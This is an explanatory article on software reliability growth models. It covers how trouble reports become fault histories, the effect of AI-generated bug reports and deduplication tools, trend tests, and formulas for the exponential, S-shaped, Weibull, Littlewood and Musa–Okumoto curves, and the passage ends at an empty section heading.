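# Predicting Software Faults from Trouble Reports: Reliability Growth Models and the Decision to Release an Upgrade

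## Faults, failures, trouble reports and upgrades

Software reliability growth modelling is a statistical method that uses the record of faults already found in a program to estimate how many remain. Engineers have used it since the early 1970s, mostly in the last stage of testing before release. They plot the number of faults found against the amount of testing done, fit a curve to the points and extend it forward. The level at which the curve flattens out is an estimate of the total number of faults, and subtracting those already found gives the number left. Reliability here means the probability that software will run without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. It grows because each repair leaves fewer faults in the program.

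### Terms

Suppose a small hotel's booking program does not recognise 29 February because its developer got the leap-year rule wrong. The wrong line of code is a fault, also called a bug or defect. When a guest asks for the night of 29 February and the program refuses, that is a failure. Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook, says a failure happens when a user notices that the program no longer does what it should.

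If a hotel's booking program mishandles 29 February, that one fault can cause forty failures when forty guests ask for that night, or none in a year without a leap day. According to *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a Shape of Code blog post on the state of the research, a user sees a problem only if a developer makes a coding mistake, a user supplies input that triggers it, and the wrong behaviour travels far enough through the program to become visible. If the date error only corrupted an internal tally that is never displayed, it could stay in the code for years.

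A trouble report is a record that a tester or user files after meeting a problem. If three of the forty guests write to the support desk, and a fourth person complains about a price he misread, the desk has four trouble reports, three about one fault and one about no fault. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes how Tandem Computers handled such reports. Once a product reached the test group, staff had to file a problem report for every failure, and developers then worked out whether it pointed to a previously unreported fault.

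An upgrade, or release, is a new version put into use. The hotel's next version corrects the leap-year rule and also lets guests pay by phone, which requires new code that probably contains new faults. Exposure is how much people have run the software or searched it for faults. An hour in which the program takes 500 bookings tests it more than an idle hour at night, so the best measure is execution time, the hours the processor spends running the program. Remaining faults are those that nobody has found yet, such as an error in the discount for parties of more than twenty when no such party has ever booked.

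### The curve of faults found

Draw a graph with exposure along the bottom and the total number of faults found so far up the side. Every discovery raises the line by one step, and the line never falls. Early in testing the steps crowd together and the line climbs steeply. Later they lie farther apart, and the line bends towards the horizontal. Lyu gives a small test log with this shape:

| Hours of testing | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 |
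|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New failures | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total so far | 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The first ten failures came about two hours apart on average, the last three nearly eight hours apart.

To infer from a flattening curve that few faults remain, we need to assume that each remaining fault has the same chance of turning up in an hour of testing. This chance is the detection rate. If it is one in a hundred, testers should find about two faults an hour when 200 remain, about one an hour when 100 remain, and about one every ten hours when ten remain. The expected number of new faults per hour, called the discovery intensity, is the detection rate multiplied by the number of remaining faults. As long as the detection rate holds steady, discovery intensity can fall only because fewer faults remain, and it falls in the same proportion.

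Lyu's log allows a rough estimate on this basis, if each failure came from a different fault and programmers repaired each fault at once. Testers found 11 faults in the first 24 hours and 3 in the last 24, so the rate of discovery fell by eight elevenths. They had found five or six faults by the middle of the first day and 22 or 23 by the middle of the third, a difference of about 17. If those 17 were eight elevenths of the faults remaining at the middle of the first day, about 23 remained then. Adding the five or six already found gives a total of about 29. Testers had found 24 by the end, which leaves about five.

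The same calculation at hour 48 gives a very different answer. There were 11 discoveries on the first day and ten on the second, a drop of only one eleventh after ten or so repairs, which implies about 120 faults in all, with 100 still to find. Until the curve has clearly begun to bend, the data contain very little information about where it will level off.

A flat stretch can also mean that testing stopped. If the testers go on holiday for a fortnight, a curve plotted against calendar time goes flat even though the remaining faults are still there. Plotting the curve against exposure removes this source of error, but not all others. Testers who keep repeating the same tests will find fewer and fewer faults, because programmers have already repaired the ones those tests can expose, while the faults in untested parts of the program remain.

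Managers use an estimate of remaining faults to predict how many problems to expect after release, and to decide whether to release now or keep testing, and for how long. Wood wanted the prediction in order to plan how many people Tandem would need to support the product and correct it in the field. A customer would care more about how often the system fails, but an hour in Tandem's test laboratory did not correspond to any known amount of customer use, so Wood could not easily convert a failure rate from testing into one for the field. Wood therefore used the number of remaining faults for both purposes, since it needs no such conversion. That number sets an upper limit on how many different failures customers could meet, though many of the remaining faults may never cause one.

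### Where the method came from

Engineers in the 1960s already had a theory of reliability for hardware, whose parts wear out. Software does not wear out, and many people doubted that the theory applied to it. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) reports that the word "software" does not appear in the 361 pages of the 1968 reliability handbook from the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. Within a few years the same centre was paying for much of the research on software reliability. Shape of Code's *1970s* (2024) estimates that it probably funded most of the evidence-based software research of the twentieth century.

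G. R. Hudson of the System Development Corporation probably built the first model in 1967. It treated errors in a program as a population with births and deaths, but Hudson described it in a memo that never reached the open literature. Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda worked on the Navy Tactical Data System, which US warships used to track targets. They circulated a model in 1971 and published it in *Software Reliability Research* (Jelinski and Moranda, 1972). Following the reasoning above, it assumes that the time to the next failure is random, that its average depends on how many faults are left, and that each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Martin Shooman independently developed much the same model. Schneidewind (1972) was also working on the Navy system, and recalled decades later that contractors used to answer, "our software does not fail".

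John Musa began working on the problem at Bell Laboratories, after some fifteen years on an anti-missile project. In a 2006 interview with Cusick, he said that the state of the art had been "basically guessing when the software would be ready". Musa's contribution, in 1975, was to measure testing in execution time, the processor time a program uses. Lyu (2002) recounts in *Software Reliability Theory* that all earlier models had used calendar time. Researchers kept finding that the best formula changed from one project to the next. Part of that variation came from how heavily people used the program in a given week, and measuring processor time removed it. Musa also claimed to be the first to use a model on an industrial project while the project was still running; others had applied their models to old data.

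Goel and Okumoto's *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (1979) then gave the idea the form that most later work builds on. It treats fault discoveries as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a random stream of events whose expected rate changes over time. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the failure rate drops by a step at each repair, while in Goel and Okumoto's it declines along a smooth curve. Lyu regards the two models as indistinguishable for practical purposes.

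Telecommunications companies had a strong reason to adopt the method. The Bell System designed its first electronic telephone exchange to be out of service for no more than two hours in forty years, and software failures could use up that allowance as easily as hardware failures. By the mid-1990s, more than 70 AT&T projects followed a common procedure for software reliability. Cusick lists users elsewhere, including Hewlett Packard, IBM, Microsoft, Tandem, the US Air Force, the Marine Corps and NASA's Space Shuttle programme. The list comes from Musa, who spent years promoting the method, and it does not show how routinely any of these organisations relied on it. Vallée (2025), in *Quantification of software reliability*, acknowledges that well-known organisations have used such models but judges that industry as a whole has adopted them less than it should have.

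### What the early models took for granted

The first models describe a program that stands still while people search it. Lyu's list of their assumptions comes down to three conditions.

- **Fixed code.** The program contains a certain number of faults when testing starts, and nobody adds to it afterwards.
- **Constant searching.** Every fault is as easy to find as every other, an hour of testing late on is as likely to expose a given fault as an hour at the start, and customers use the program much as testers did.
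- **Perfect repair.** Programmers correct each fault the moment it shows itself, and the correction introduces no new one.

Wood compared conditions like these with practice at Tandem and found that none held strictly. Programmers added new code throughout the test period. Tests of unusual situations tended to find more faults per hour, and reruns to confirm a repair tended to find fewer. Repairs took time, and an unrepaired fault could keep testers from reaching others behind it. Repairs also introduced new faults, which testers were less likely to catch because they did not usually test the repaired code as thoroughly as the original. Wood thought small departures from the conditions were probably indistinguishable from noise in the data, but large ones might require a different model.

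The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), written for the US defence department, is more critical of growth models. It finds that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because corrections sometimes add defects, so that reliability goes down as well as up. The disagreement comes partly from the setting. The council was judging systems that contractors were still building, whereas Wood fitted curves only to the final test of major releases, after the developers had declared the product ready. Wood left out interim and repair releases because Tandem's testing of them varied too much.

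Software that changes every few weeks looks more like the cases that Wood left out. According to Mason and Ravichandran (2026), *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, Google released a new version of its Chrome browser every four weeks from 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023. On 8 September 2026 it switched to a new version every two weeks. Under the published timetable, the code for version 154 split off on 31 August, eight days before version 153 reached most users, so users' reports on one version arrive when the next already exists. Code that changes this often has no fixed number of faults to count down, because each upgrade removes some and adds others.

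The search for faults is not constant either. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, attribute a higher volume of patches to AI tools that find faults automatically, along with bug reports from the community. When the tools improve, the curve of faults found can turn upwards even though the code is no worse, and in the early models the upturn would imply that the code contains more faults. Perfect repair is also harder to assume when a fix goes out within days, because there is less time to find out what else it has broken. Researchers still apply the models to systems of this kind. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) uses them to forecast outages of machine-learning services, but notes that fixing one defect may introduce another.

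### Counting faults and ranking files

Separate research aims to identify which files or modules are most likely to contain faults. It relies largely on data about the code and its history, such as how complex a file is, how many other files depend on it, and how much programmers have changed it lately. The National Research Council cites work from 2000 by Graves and colleagues, who scored each module by its past changes, giving the most weight to large and recent ones. The council sees important advantages in such measures, partly because they are available early, whereas by the time software fails in operation, correcting it is no longer cheap.

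A test manager can use a ranking of files to decide where to send the testers, but not to estimate how many faults the release contains. The hotel's date-handling file can top the list whether the program has three faults or three hundred. A growth curve can give an estimate that about five faults remain, but not where they are. Some models estimate the total from features of the code, such as its length and the nesting of its loops, and these are useful before testing has produced any reports. Growth models estimate it from the reports. The manager's two questions, what to expect after release and whether to release now, both concern the total for the whole release, so a ranking of files cannot answer them.

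## Turning trouble reports into a fault history

To fit a growth curve, an analyst needs the total exposure and the number of different faults found by the end of each week, but a company's files contain dated trouble reports. Converting the reports into these weekly totals takes several decisions, each of which can raise or lower the estimate of remaining faults.

The analyst first has to choose when to start counting. Tandem's developers seldom filed reports on products they were still writing, because filing could take longer than fixing the problem. Wood therefore began the count when a product reached the test group. An earlier start would have added weeks of testing that left almost no reports, so the curve would have begun with a misleading flat stretch.

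### Duplicates and reports that are not faults

Tandem's developers used the word "smoke" for reports that did not lead them to a new fault. Some came from people who had misunderstood how a product should behave, and developers closed those with a note that it worked as intended. The rest were rediscoveries of faults already on file. Wood put smoke at 30–40% of all reports during testing and attributed the large share to the many groups using the same products at once. After release the share was usually higher, since many customers can run into the same failure.

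The share of trouble reports that reveal no new fault changes during testing. If it stayed constant, an analyst could leave those reports in and scale down the final estimate. But when more groups join the testing, rediscoveries of known faults increase, and the curve of raw reports keeps climbing after new faults have become rare. The estimate of remaining faults then comes out too high.

When analysts merge duplicate reports, they should give the fault the date of the earliest one. To do this, they need a link from each duplicate to the original, but some people mark a report as a duplicate without adding the link, according to *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a catalogue of good practice.

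Even careful staff miss duplicate reports of the same fault. In *Component Testing Is Not Enough*, Eldh, Punnekkat and colleagues (2007) traced 362 trouble reports at the telecoms company Ericsson back to the code. Programmers had already dealt with these reports, which all concerned one part of a large system. Managers had already removed the duplicates they could see, but another 67 went unrecognised until the repair because their symptoms looked different. Of the other 295 reports, only 170 came from faults in the code. The rest included requests for changes, trouble with the build system and 39 cases that the researchers could not classify because programmers had rewritten whole files. Some of the 170 involved more than one fault, so the final count was 204 faults.

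The 362 reports corresponded to 204 faults, but no simple rule connects the two numbers, partly because different faults can cause the same failure. Tracing a report to its fault was also slow. It could take three days to two weeks without a label linking the report to the files that programmers had changed, and took between an hour and two days with one.

Counting reports can also understate the number of faults. *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025) examines 812 reports in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that researchers use for experiments. Of these reports, 29 covered more than one bug each and 66 bugs in total, so counting reports would miss 37 bugs.

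Few analysts have the resources for Ericsson's kind of tracing, so most take a shortcut. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, collected more than 380,000 reports from 88 projects. They kept those with a label such as "bug" or "defect", dropped those marked as duplicates and counted each remaining report as one fault. At Ericsson, this method would have counted the 67 unrecognised duplicates as separate faults.

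### Severity

Tandem graded each problem by how urgently the customer needed a solution, from 0 (the customer could live with it indefinitely) to 3 (intolerable). Wood modelled only grades 2 and 3. Milder problems rarely got in the testers' way, so testers rarely reported them, and a curve fitted to the few reports they did make would mostly have measured their willingness to report. The resulting estimate covers only serious faults. It would leave out a fault that made the hotel's booking program print a guest's name in the wrong font, although guests may well call the support desk about it.

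An analyst should also use the grade a developer assigns after investigating the problem, rather than the reporter's. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, most of the bugs sent to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that the senders have wrongly classed as security problems. The grading standard should stay the same throughout. If managers become stricter about what counts as serious as the shipping date approaches, the curve will flatten even though the program has not improved.

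### Assigning a fault to a release

Tandem's staff filed each report against the release they were testing, even if a programmer had made the mistake years before. Wood accepted this because it is very hard to find out when a mistake was made, and because old code sometimes becomes faulty only when the code around it changes. A release's fault count therefore includes some faults from earlier releases and omits some that are found only in later ones. Wood expected these two errors to be similar in size. They will be if each release inherits about as many faults as it passes on, but a release that follows a badly tested one will appear to have introduced more faults than it did.

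Bug reports in open-source projects often don't say which release the fault affects. *Predicting Software Reliability in Softwarized Networks* (Özkan, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) studies ONAP and ONOS, two projects that make software for running computer networks. It assigns each fault to the earliest release that its report lists as affected. About 9.5% of ONAP's 11,666 bug reports and 45% of ONOS's 2,301 listed no affected release, so the paper assigns these by date. It counts a report filed in the two weeks after a release towards that release, not the next one, which was already in development.

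A date rule assigns faults found late to the next release, so the old release appears to have fewer faults than it did and the new one more. The problem is worse in ONOS, which supports some versions for a long time and so still receives reports on them after newer ones have come out. Özkan and colleagues then tried to predict the number of bugs in each release from the size of the code and the amount of change. With their best method, the median error was 12% for ONAP and 49% for ONOS. They suspect that missing labels, irregular release dates and the long-supported versions explain part of the gap. Small numbers probably contribute too, because one ONOS release had only two recorded bugs, so a forecast of six would count as a 200% error.

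The Linux kernel's developers avoid the problem by refusing reports without a version. In their documentation, they ask for an exact version or the identifier of a specific code change, and they don't accept "latest mainline", which means something different every week. According to the same documentation, a significant part of the reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. If such a report had no version, a date rule would assign an old, repaired fault to the newest release.

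### Choosing the measure of exposure

Wood could measure Tandem's testing in calendar weeks, number of tests or hours of execution time. To keep the real figures confidential, Wood rescaled the data for all four releases so that Release 1 had 100 faults and 10,000 hours, without changing the proportions. The table divides the first 14 weeks of testing on Release 4 in half.

| Release 4 | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–14 |
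|---|---|---|
| New faults | 19 | 19 |
| Hours of execution | 3,593 | 6,471 |
| New faults per 1,000 hours | 5.3 | 2.9 |

Testers needed nearly twice as many execution hours to find the same number of faults in the second half of testing as in the first. The slowdown didn't show in calendar time, because they were still finding faults as fast per week. At week 15, Wood fitted the exponential curve, which the next section explains, to both measures. The fit gave a total of 457 faults using calendar weeks and 48 using execution hours. The calendar fit had given no answer before that week, and by week 19 its estimate had fallen only to 85. Testers found 42 faults in Release 4, and nine more were found in the first year of use, for a total of 51.

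The number of tests was also a poor measure. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while a single demanding test could take 24 hours and was more likely to expose a fault. Testers ran many of the quick, simple tests early, so after three weeks on Release 3 they had completed 22% of the tests but only 14% of the test hours. At the end of testing, the curve fitted to the number of tests predicted 132 faults, and the curve fitted to test hours predicted 84. Testing and the first year of use revealed 81.

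Analysts who measure testing by execution time must still decide whose hours to count. In Release 4, groups that were testing other products reported many of the faults, so Wood added those groups' hours to the total. The good result for that release depends partly on this adjustment, which Wood made during testing rather than in hindsight. For Release 1, Wood tried counting rerun hours at half value because reruns tend to find fewer new faults. This raised the estimated total from 133 to 159, further from the true figure of 134.

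Volunteers who find a fault in an open-source program rarely log how long they ran it, so analysts of such projects often have only calendar dates to work with. Mičko and colleagues point out that many applications now collect data on their own use, which could substitute for the missing logs.

### Weekly totals

Ideally, the history would give the exact time each fault was found. Tandem's reports carried a time stamp, but testers sometimes saved up a week's reports and filed them together, so the stamps were reliable only to the week. Wood checked whether this mattered by spreading Release 4's faults over the days of each week, once at random and once at even intervals, and fitting the curve again. At week 10 the three versions gave estimated totals of 84, 149 and 116, because there was not yet enough data to determine the total. From week 13 they were never more than two faults apart. Weekly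 counts were good enough, so Tandem did not have to change how it collected its data.

### Reports still waiting for analysis

Developers need time to decide whether a report concerns a new fault. At Tandem, they analysed about half the reports within one week and 90% within two. Developers can't count a fault until they have analysed its report, so the counts for the most recent weeks are too low.

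If testers had filed each week's reports on its last day, a manager looking at the Tandem data for Release 2 at the end of week 8 would have seen about 90% of the faults from week 6, half of those from week 7 and none from week 8.

| Week of testing, Release 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in that week's reports | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Known by the end of week 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 | 0 |

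Testers were finding faults at an increasing rate and had reported 75, but the manager's curve would have levelled off at about 54. Anyone who read that curve as reliability growth would have been tempted to release the upgrade.

The safe remedy is to leave out the last two weeks of data, but then the estimate is two weeks old on the day of the decision. Chrome now releases a new version every two weeks. If its developers worked at Tandem's pace, they would still have a tenth of the reports to read when the next version came out.

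Wood found it better to count the reports, since a manager knows their number at once, and convert them into faults afterwards. In the example, testers had filed 71 reports by the end of week 5, and these contained 40 faults, a ratio of 56%. By the end of week 8 there were 123 reports, and 56% of 123 is 69 faults, much closer to the true 75 than the 54 that developers had confirmed.

Wood did the same with the whole curve. By the end of testing, Release 2 had 195 reports and 120 faults, a ratio of 62%. A curve fitted to the reports predicted an eventual total of 278 reports, which is 171 faults at that ratio. The curve fitted to the faults predicted 184. For Release 3, the two methods predicted 88 and 84 faults. The forecasts from reports also stabilized earlier, because there are more reports than faults to fit.

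The agreement between the two methods shows only that reports can replace faults as the input. Both estimates for Release 2 were far too high, because customers found only eight more faults in its first year, bringing the total to 128. Wood's estimates for the earlier weeks also appear to use the ratio from the end of testing, which no manager would have had at the time. This made little difference, because the ratio stayed between 59% and 62% from week 8 of Release 2 onwards.

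The shortcut works only if the ratio stays constant. The ratio could change at Ericsson, where Eldh and colleagues saw the number of duplicates fall as the company improved its testing. Unread reports may also differ from those developers have read, since developers can probably close a report of a simple misunderstanding faster than one of an obscure crash.

### Machine-written reports

Since 2025, language models have changed both the number of reports and the share that are useful. Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has unusually clear figures, though only for security reports. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on a curl developer's blog, about 20% of the project's security reports in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop" (worthless machine-written text), and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. By April 2026, according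 to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) on the same blog, the slop had stopped, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described a real vulnerability. Applying the 2025 ratio to the 2026 reports would have given about a third of the actual number of vulnerabilities.

Other projects still struggle with poor reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze the scheme that pays outsiders for finding bugs in its open-source code, and that technology companies are complaining about large numbers of badly researched reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that slop affects large projects most. An analyst therefore cannot use another project's ratio, and has to recalculate even the project's own every few weeks.

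Duplicate reports have become more common as report quality has improved. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that it went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. Most are now correct, but every day two people report the same bug, which Tarreau says never happened before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, this happens because researchers run the same tools on the same code and cannot see one another's reports on a private list. Counting raw reports makes one fault that three people find on the same day look like a sudden burst of discovery.

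Reading reports has become slower too. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) reports that one account sent QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, 120 plausible reports within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and it took a while to work out that it concerned a program that stops when given corrupted data. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential reports concern parts of the code with too few maintainers, and Bennée thinks it unlikely that anyone will look at those reports again. If nobody does, the count of confirmed faults in those parts will stay low however many the code contains.

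### Automatic removal of duplicates

Software can do some of the reading, and it does best with crashes. A crashing program can leave a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment, which a tool can compare with other traces. SAP uses such a tool on its HANA database. According to *K-Detector* (2022), engineers who reviewed 203 recent crashes confirmed the tool's result for 197 of them, of which 157 were repeats and 40 were new. Crashes can outnumber faults by far more than that. The test collection in *GPTrace* (2025) has 344,502 crashing inputs and only 61 labelled bugs, more than 5,600 inputs for each bug. The labels are meant to be the right answers, but one of them only repeats inputs filed under two others.

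Reports in ordinary prose are harder to match because two people may describe the same fault in different words. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, where one user wrote of an "overlap" and another complained that the program "loads them twice". None of the three best tools of the time matched the two reports.

Newer tools usually work in two steps. A quick search picks out the most similar earlier reports, and a language model then judges whether any of them describes the same fault. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) points out that the model cannot recognise a match that the search missed. In that study, a model trained specifically on stack traces beat a general-purpose pipeline of this kind. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs that AI agents find in code, the search passed 472 of 474 duplicates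 to the next step. But the reports in that study named the file and lines at fault, which few customers could do.

Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, applied language models to prose reports on firmware, the software that starts a computer. Their system looks for invalid and duplicate reports, sets a priority and picks a developer. It cut the average time for these steps from about 11 days to about seven minutes. That would nearly eliminate the gap in the fault history for recent weeks, though the trial covered only 75 reports.

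Tools like this introduce their own biases. Siavash and colleagues instructed the model to treat a report as valid, and as not a duplicate, whenever it was in doubt. This is sensible for a maintainer, because discarding a real fault is worse than wasting an hour, but it inflates a fault count. Another of their rules can make the count too low, because it treats a report with too little information to investigate as invalid, even if there is a real fault behind it.

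A team can measure these errors by checking samples by hand. Suppose a tool counts 200 reports as separate faults and discards 100. A developer checks 50 of the 200 and finds five duplicates, then checks 25 of the 100 and finds one real fault missing from the list. The best estimate is 180 faults from the first group and four from the second, 184 in all. The team should repeat the check during testing, because a changing error rate will distort the curve.

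## Fitting a reliability growth model and estimating the faults that remain

With a clean fault history, an analyst can fit a curve to it and read off how many faults remain. The example here is Release 1 at Tandem, for which Wood published these running totals, scaled to 100 faults and 10,000 hours:

| Week | Hours | Faults | Week | Hours | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 519 | 16 | 11 | 6,539 | 81 |
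| 2 | 968 | 24 | 12 | 7,083 | 86 |
| 3 | 1,430 | 27 | 13 | 7,487 | 90 |
| 4 | 1,893 | 33 | 14 | 7,846 | 93 |
| 5 | 2,490 | 41 | 15 | 8,205 | 96 |
| 6 | 3,058 | 49 | 16 | 8,564 | 98 |
| 7 | 3,625 | 54 | 17 | 8,923 | 99 |
| 8 | 4,422 | 58 | 18 | 9,282 | 100 |
| 9 | 5,218 | 69 | 19 | 9,641 | 100 |
| 10 | 5,823 | 75 | 20 | 10,000 | 100 |

### Testing for growth

A growth model gives sensible answers only if the rate at which testers find new faults is falling. Tsang's *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis* describes a rough check, which is to divide the number of new faults in each period of testing by the hours tested. In Release 1, the rate per 1,000 hours was 16.5 faults up to week 5, about ten from week 5 to week 13, and four after that.

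The Laplace test condenses this comparison into one number. If testers find faults at a steady rate for T hours, the average discovery time should be about T/2. If the rate is falling, more of the discoveries come early and the average is lower. For n faults, the test statistic is

u = (average discovery time − T/2) / (T × √(1/(12n)))

The denominator is how far the average would typically differ from T/2 by chance alone. When discovery is steady, u is usually between −2 and 2 and falls below −1.6 only about one time in twenty, so a strongly negative value is evidence of reliability growth.

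Wood had only weekly totals, so the simplest approach is to assume that each fault was found in the middle of its week. The average discovery time for Release 1 is then 3,643 hours, which is before the halfway point of 5,000 hours, and u is −4.7. This value is somewhat uncertain because the data were scaled and u depends on the real number of faults. If Tandem's testers had really found 50 faults, u would be −3.3, which is still clear evidence of reliability growth.

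The trend in Release 2 was much less clear after eight weeks. Testers had found 75 faults in 4,880 hours, on average about 2,330 hours into testing. The half-way point was 2,440 hours, so u was only −0.7, a value that a constant discovery rate could easily produce. Testers were finding more faults per week as testing went on, but their rate per hour was nearly the same as at the start.

The same comparison shows whether the simplest growth model can give an estimate. If the average discovery time is at or above the half-way point, the data contain no sign that faults are running out, and the best-fitting total number of faults is infinite. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, calculated that this happens about half the time for a large program early in testing, even if every assumption of the model is true. Testers have removed so few faults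 that the discovery rate has hardly changed, and the average is as likely to be above the half-way point as below it.

The analyst may not notice that the estimate is infinite, because fitting software often reports only that it failed to converge. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found one set of industrial data in which the estimate remained infinite for the first 150 failures.

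An average slightly below the half-way point gives a finite estimate, but often a useless one. For Release 2 at week 8, the exponential curve described below would have estimated a total of about 310 faults, whereas testers and customers eventually found 128.

Passing the test does not show why discovery slowed, and *Software Reliability Trend Analyses* lists less effective testing among the undesirable causes.

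### The exponential model

Jelinski and Moranda's model starts with N faults in the program, all with the same detection rate, φ (phi). The discovery intensity is therefore φN at the start and φ(N − 1) after the first repair. While testers are looking for fault number i, it is

φ(N − i + 1)

The average wait for that fault is one divided by the intensity.

The same assumption also gives the shape of the whole curve. Each fault's chance of still being hidden shrinks by the same proportion every hour, so after t hours it is e^(−φt). The expected number of faults found by then is N(1 − e^(−φt)).

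Goel and Okumoto reached this curve by treating discovery as a smooth flow. Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, a the expected total and b the detection rate. The flow of new faults is proportional to the number still hidden:

m′(t) = b[a − m(t)]

Since testers have found nothing at the start, m(0) = 0, and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The discovery intensity is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt). It starts at ab and halves every 0.69/b hours. The number of faults found between two times follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. Its average is the rise in the curve between those times.

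During a month without discoveries, the intensity stays the same in Jelinski and Moranda's model but keeps falling in Goel and Okumoto's. Jelinski and Moranda's total, N, is the actual number of faults in this program. Goel and Okumoto's total, a, is the average over many programs written in the same way, so one program may have a few more or fewer faults than a.

The early models assume fixed code and perfect repair, which keep the total number of faults, a, constant. If a repair works only with probability p, the intensity after i − 1 repairs is φ[N − p(i − 1)], so with p = 0.9, a hundred repairs remove 90 faults on average. If programmers add a large amount of code during testing, the total jumps, and Wood used a two-stage model for that case.

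Constant searching keeps b the same in every hour and for every fault. The formula also requires independence, meaning that finding one fault does not change the chance of finding another. According to Lyu, a study of 15 projects found no significant correlation between failures. Wood also thought independence was a reasonable assumption, except when one product had fallen behind schedule and reached the test group before its own developers had checked it thoroughly. Tests of that product could then expose a disproportionate share of the faults.

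### Curves with other shapes

Most alternatives to the exponential curve change the assumption about b.

The delayed S-shaped model is for testing that starts slowly:

m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)]

The curve of the delayed S-shaped model is nearly flat at first, is steepest at t = 1/b and then levels off. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* explains the shape by two steps, in which testers see a failure and then someone isolates the fault behind it. Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju (2024), in *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction*, attribute the slow start to late reporting and to faults that hide other faults. In Wood's example, testers of an application first run into faults in the operating system, so they use up test hours but find few faults in the application until someone repairs the operating system.

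The Weibull model has a third parameter, c, that lets the detection rate rise or fall:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt^c))

The Weibull curve is the exponential curve when c = 1. Each remaining fault becomes easier to find as testing goes on if c is above 1, and harder if c is below 1. Wood fitted the Weibull curve to Release 1 and got the same results as with the exponential curve.

Mičko and colleagues fitted nine models to 88 open-source projects. The Weibull curve fitted better than the exponential curve, accounting on average for 97.6% of the variation in the running totals, compared with 93.5%. But the Weibull curve has an extra parameter, which can help it fit past data more closely even if it doesn't improve the forecasts. The same paper cites an earlier study of five projects in which the Weibull curve gave the worst predictions despite having the best fit.

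Littlewood's model drops the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy faults, each with a 1 in 100 chance of turning up in an hour, and 50 hard ones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. After 500 hours, testers will have found nearly all the easy faults and two or three of the hard ones, about 52 in total. Discovery will have slowed to less than one fault per 100 hours, and an exponential curve fitted to these discoveries will level off close to 52 even though 48 faults remain.

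Littlewood let the detection rates vary from fault to fault according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Averaging over it gives

m(t) = a[1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α)]

The average detection rate of the faults still hidden is α/(β + t). It falls during testing because testers find the easy faults first. The curve therefore flattens more slowly than the exponential and usually gives a higher estimate of the remaining faults.

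Lyu explains why the exponential curve often works even though faults differ in their detection rates. If the rates differ only a little, an exponential curve with the average rate approximates the true one well. The main correction lowers the number of faults that testers find in a given time, and it grows with the spread of the rates. An analyst who ignores the spread will tend to conclude too early that the faults are running out, and so estimate too few remaining faults. Littlewood and Sofer report that Jelinski and Moranda's model made the software look more reliable than it was in almost every data set they analysed. They suspected that this was due to both poor estimation and the model's assumption that every repair brings the same improvement.

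The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model has no finite total:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

Here λ₀ is the starting intensity, and each discovery lowers the intensity by the same proportion rather than by the same amount. If the intensity starts at 20 faults per 1,000 hours and θ = 0.02, the intensity falls to 7.4 after 50 discoveries, 2.7 after 100 and 1.0 after 150. The reasoning is that some functions run far more often than others, so early repairs matter more than later ones.

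This model assumes that a program has infinitely many faults. No real program does, but Wood points out that programmers usually rewrite the code before anyone has found every fault. An analyst who uses the model cannot estimate how many faults remain, and must instead forecast the number that testers or customers will find in a given period.

| Model | Expected faults found by time t | Detection rate of a remaining fault |
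|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | b, constant |
| Delayed S-shaped | a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)] | b²t/(1 + bt), rises towards b |
| Weibull | a(1 − e^(−bt^c)) | bct^(c−1), rises or falls |
| Littlewood | a[1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α)] | α/(β + t), falls |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | undefined, as there is no finite total |

Wood's estimates of the total faults in Release 1 ranged from 102 to 462, depending on the curve fitted. The exponential curve is the usual starting point, and Wood preferred it.

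### Estimating a and b

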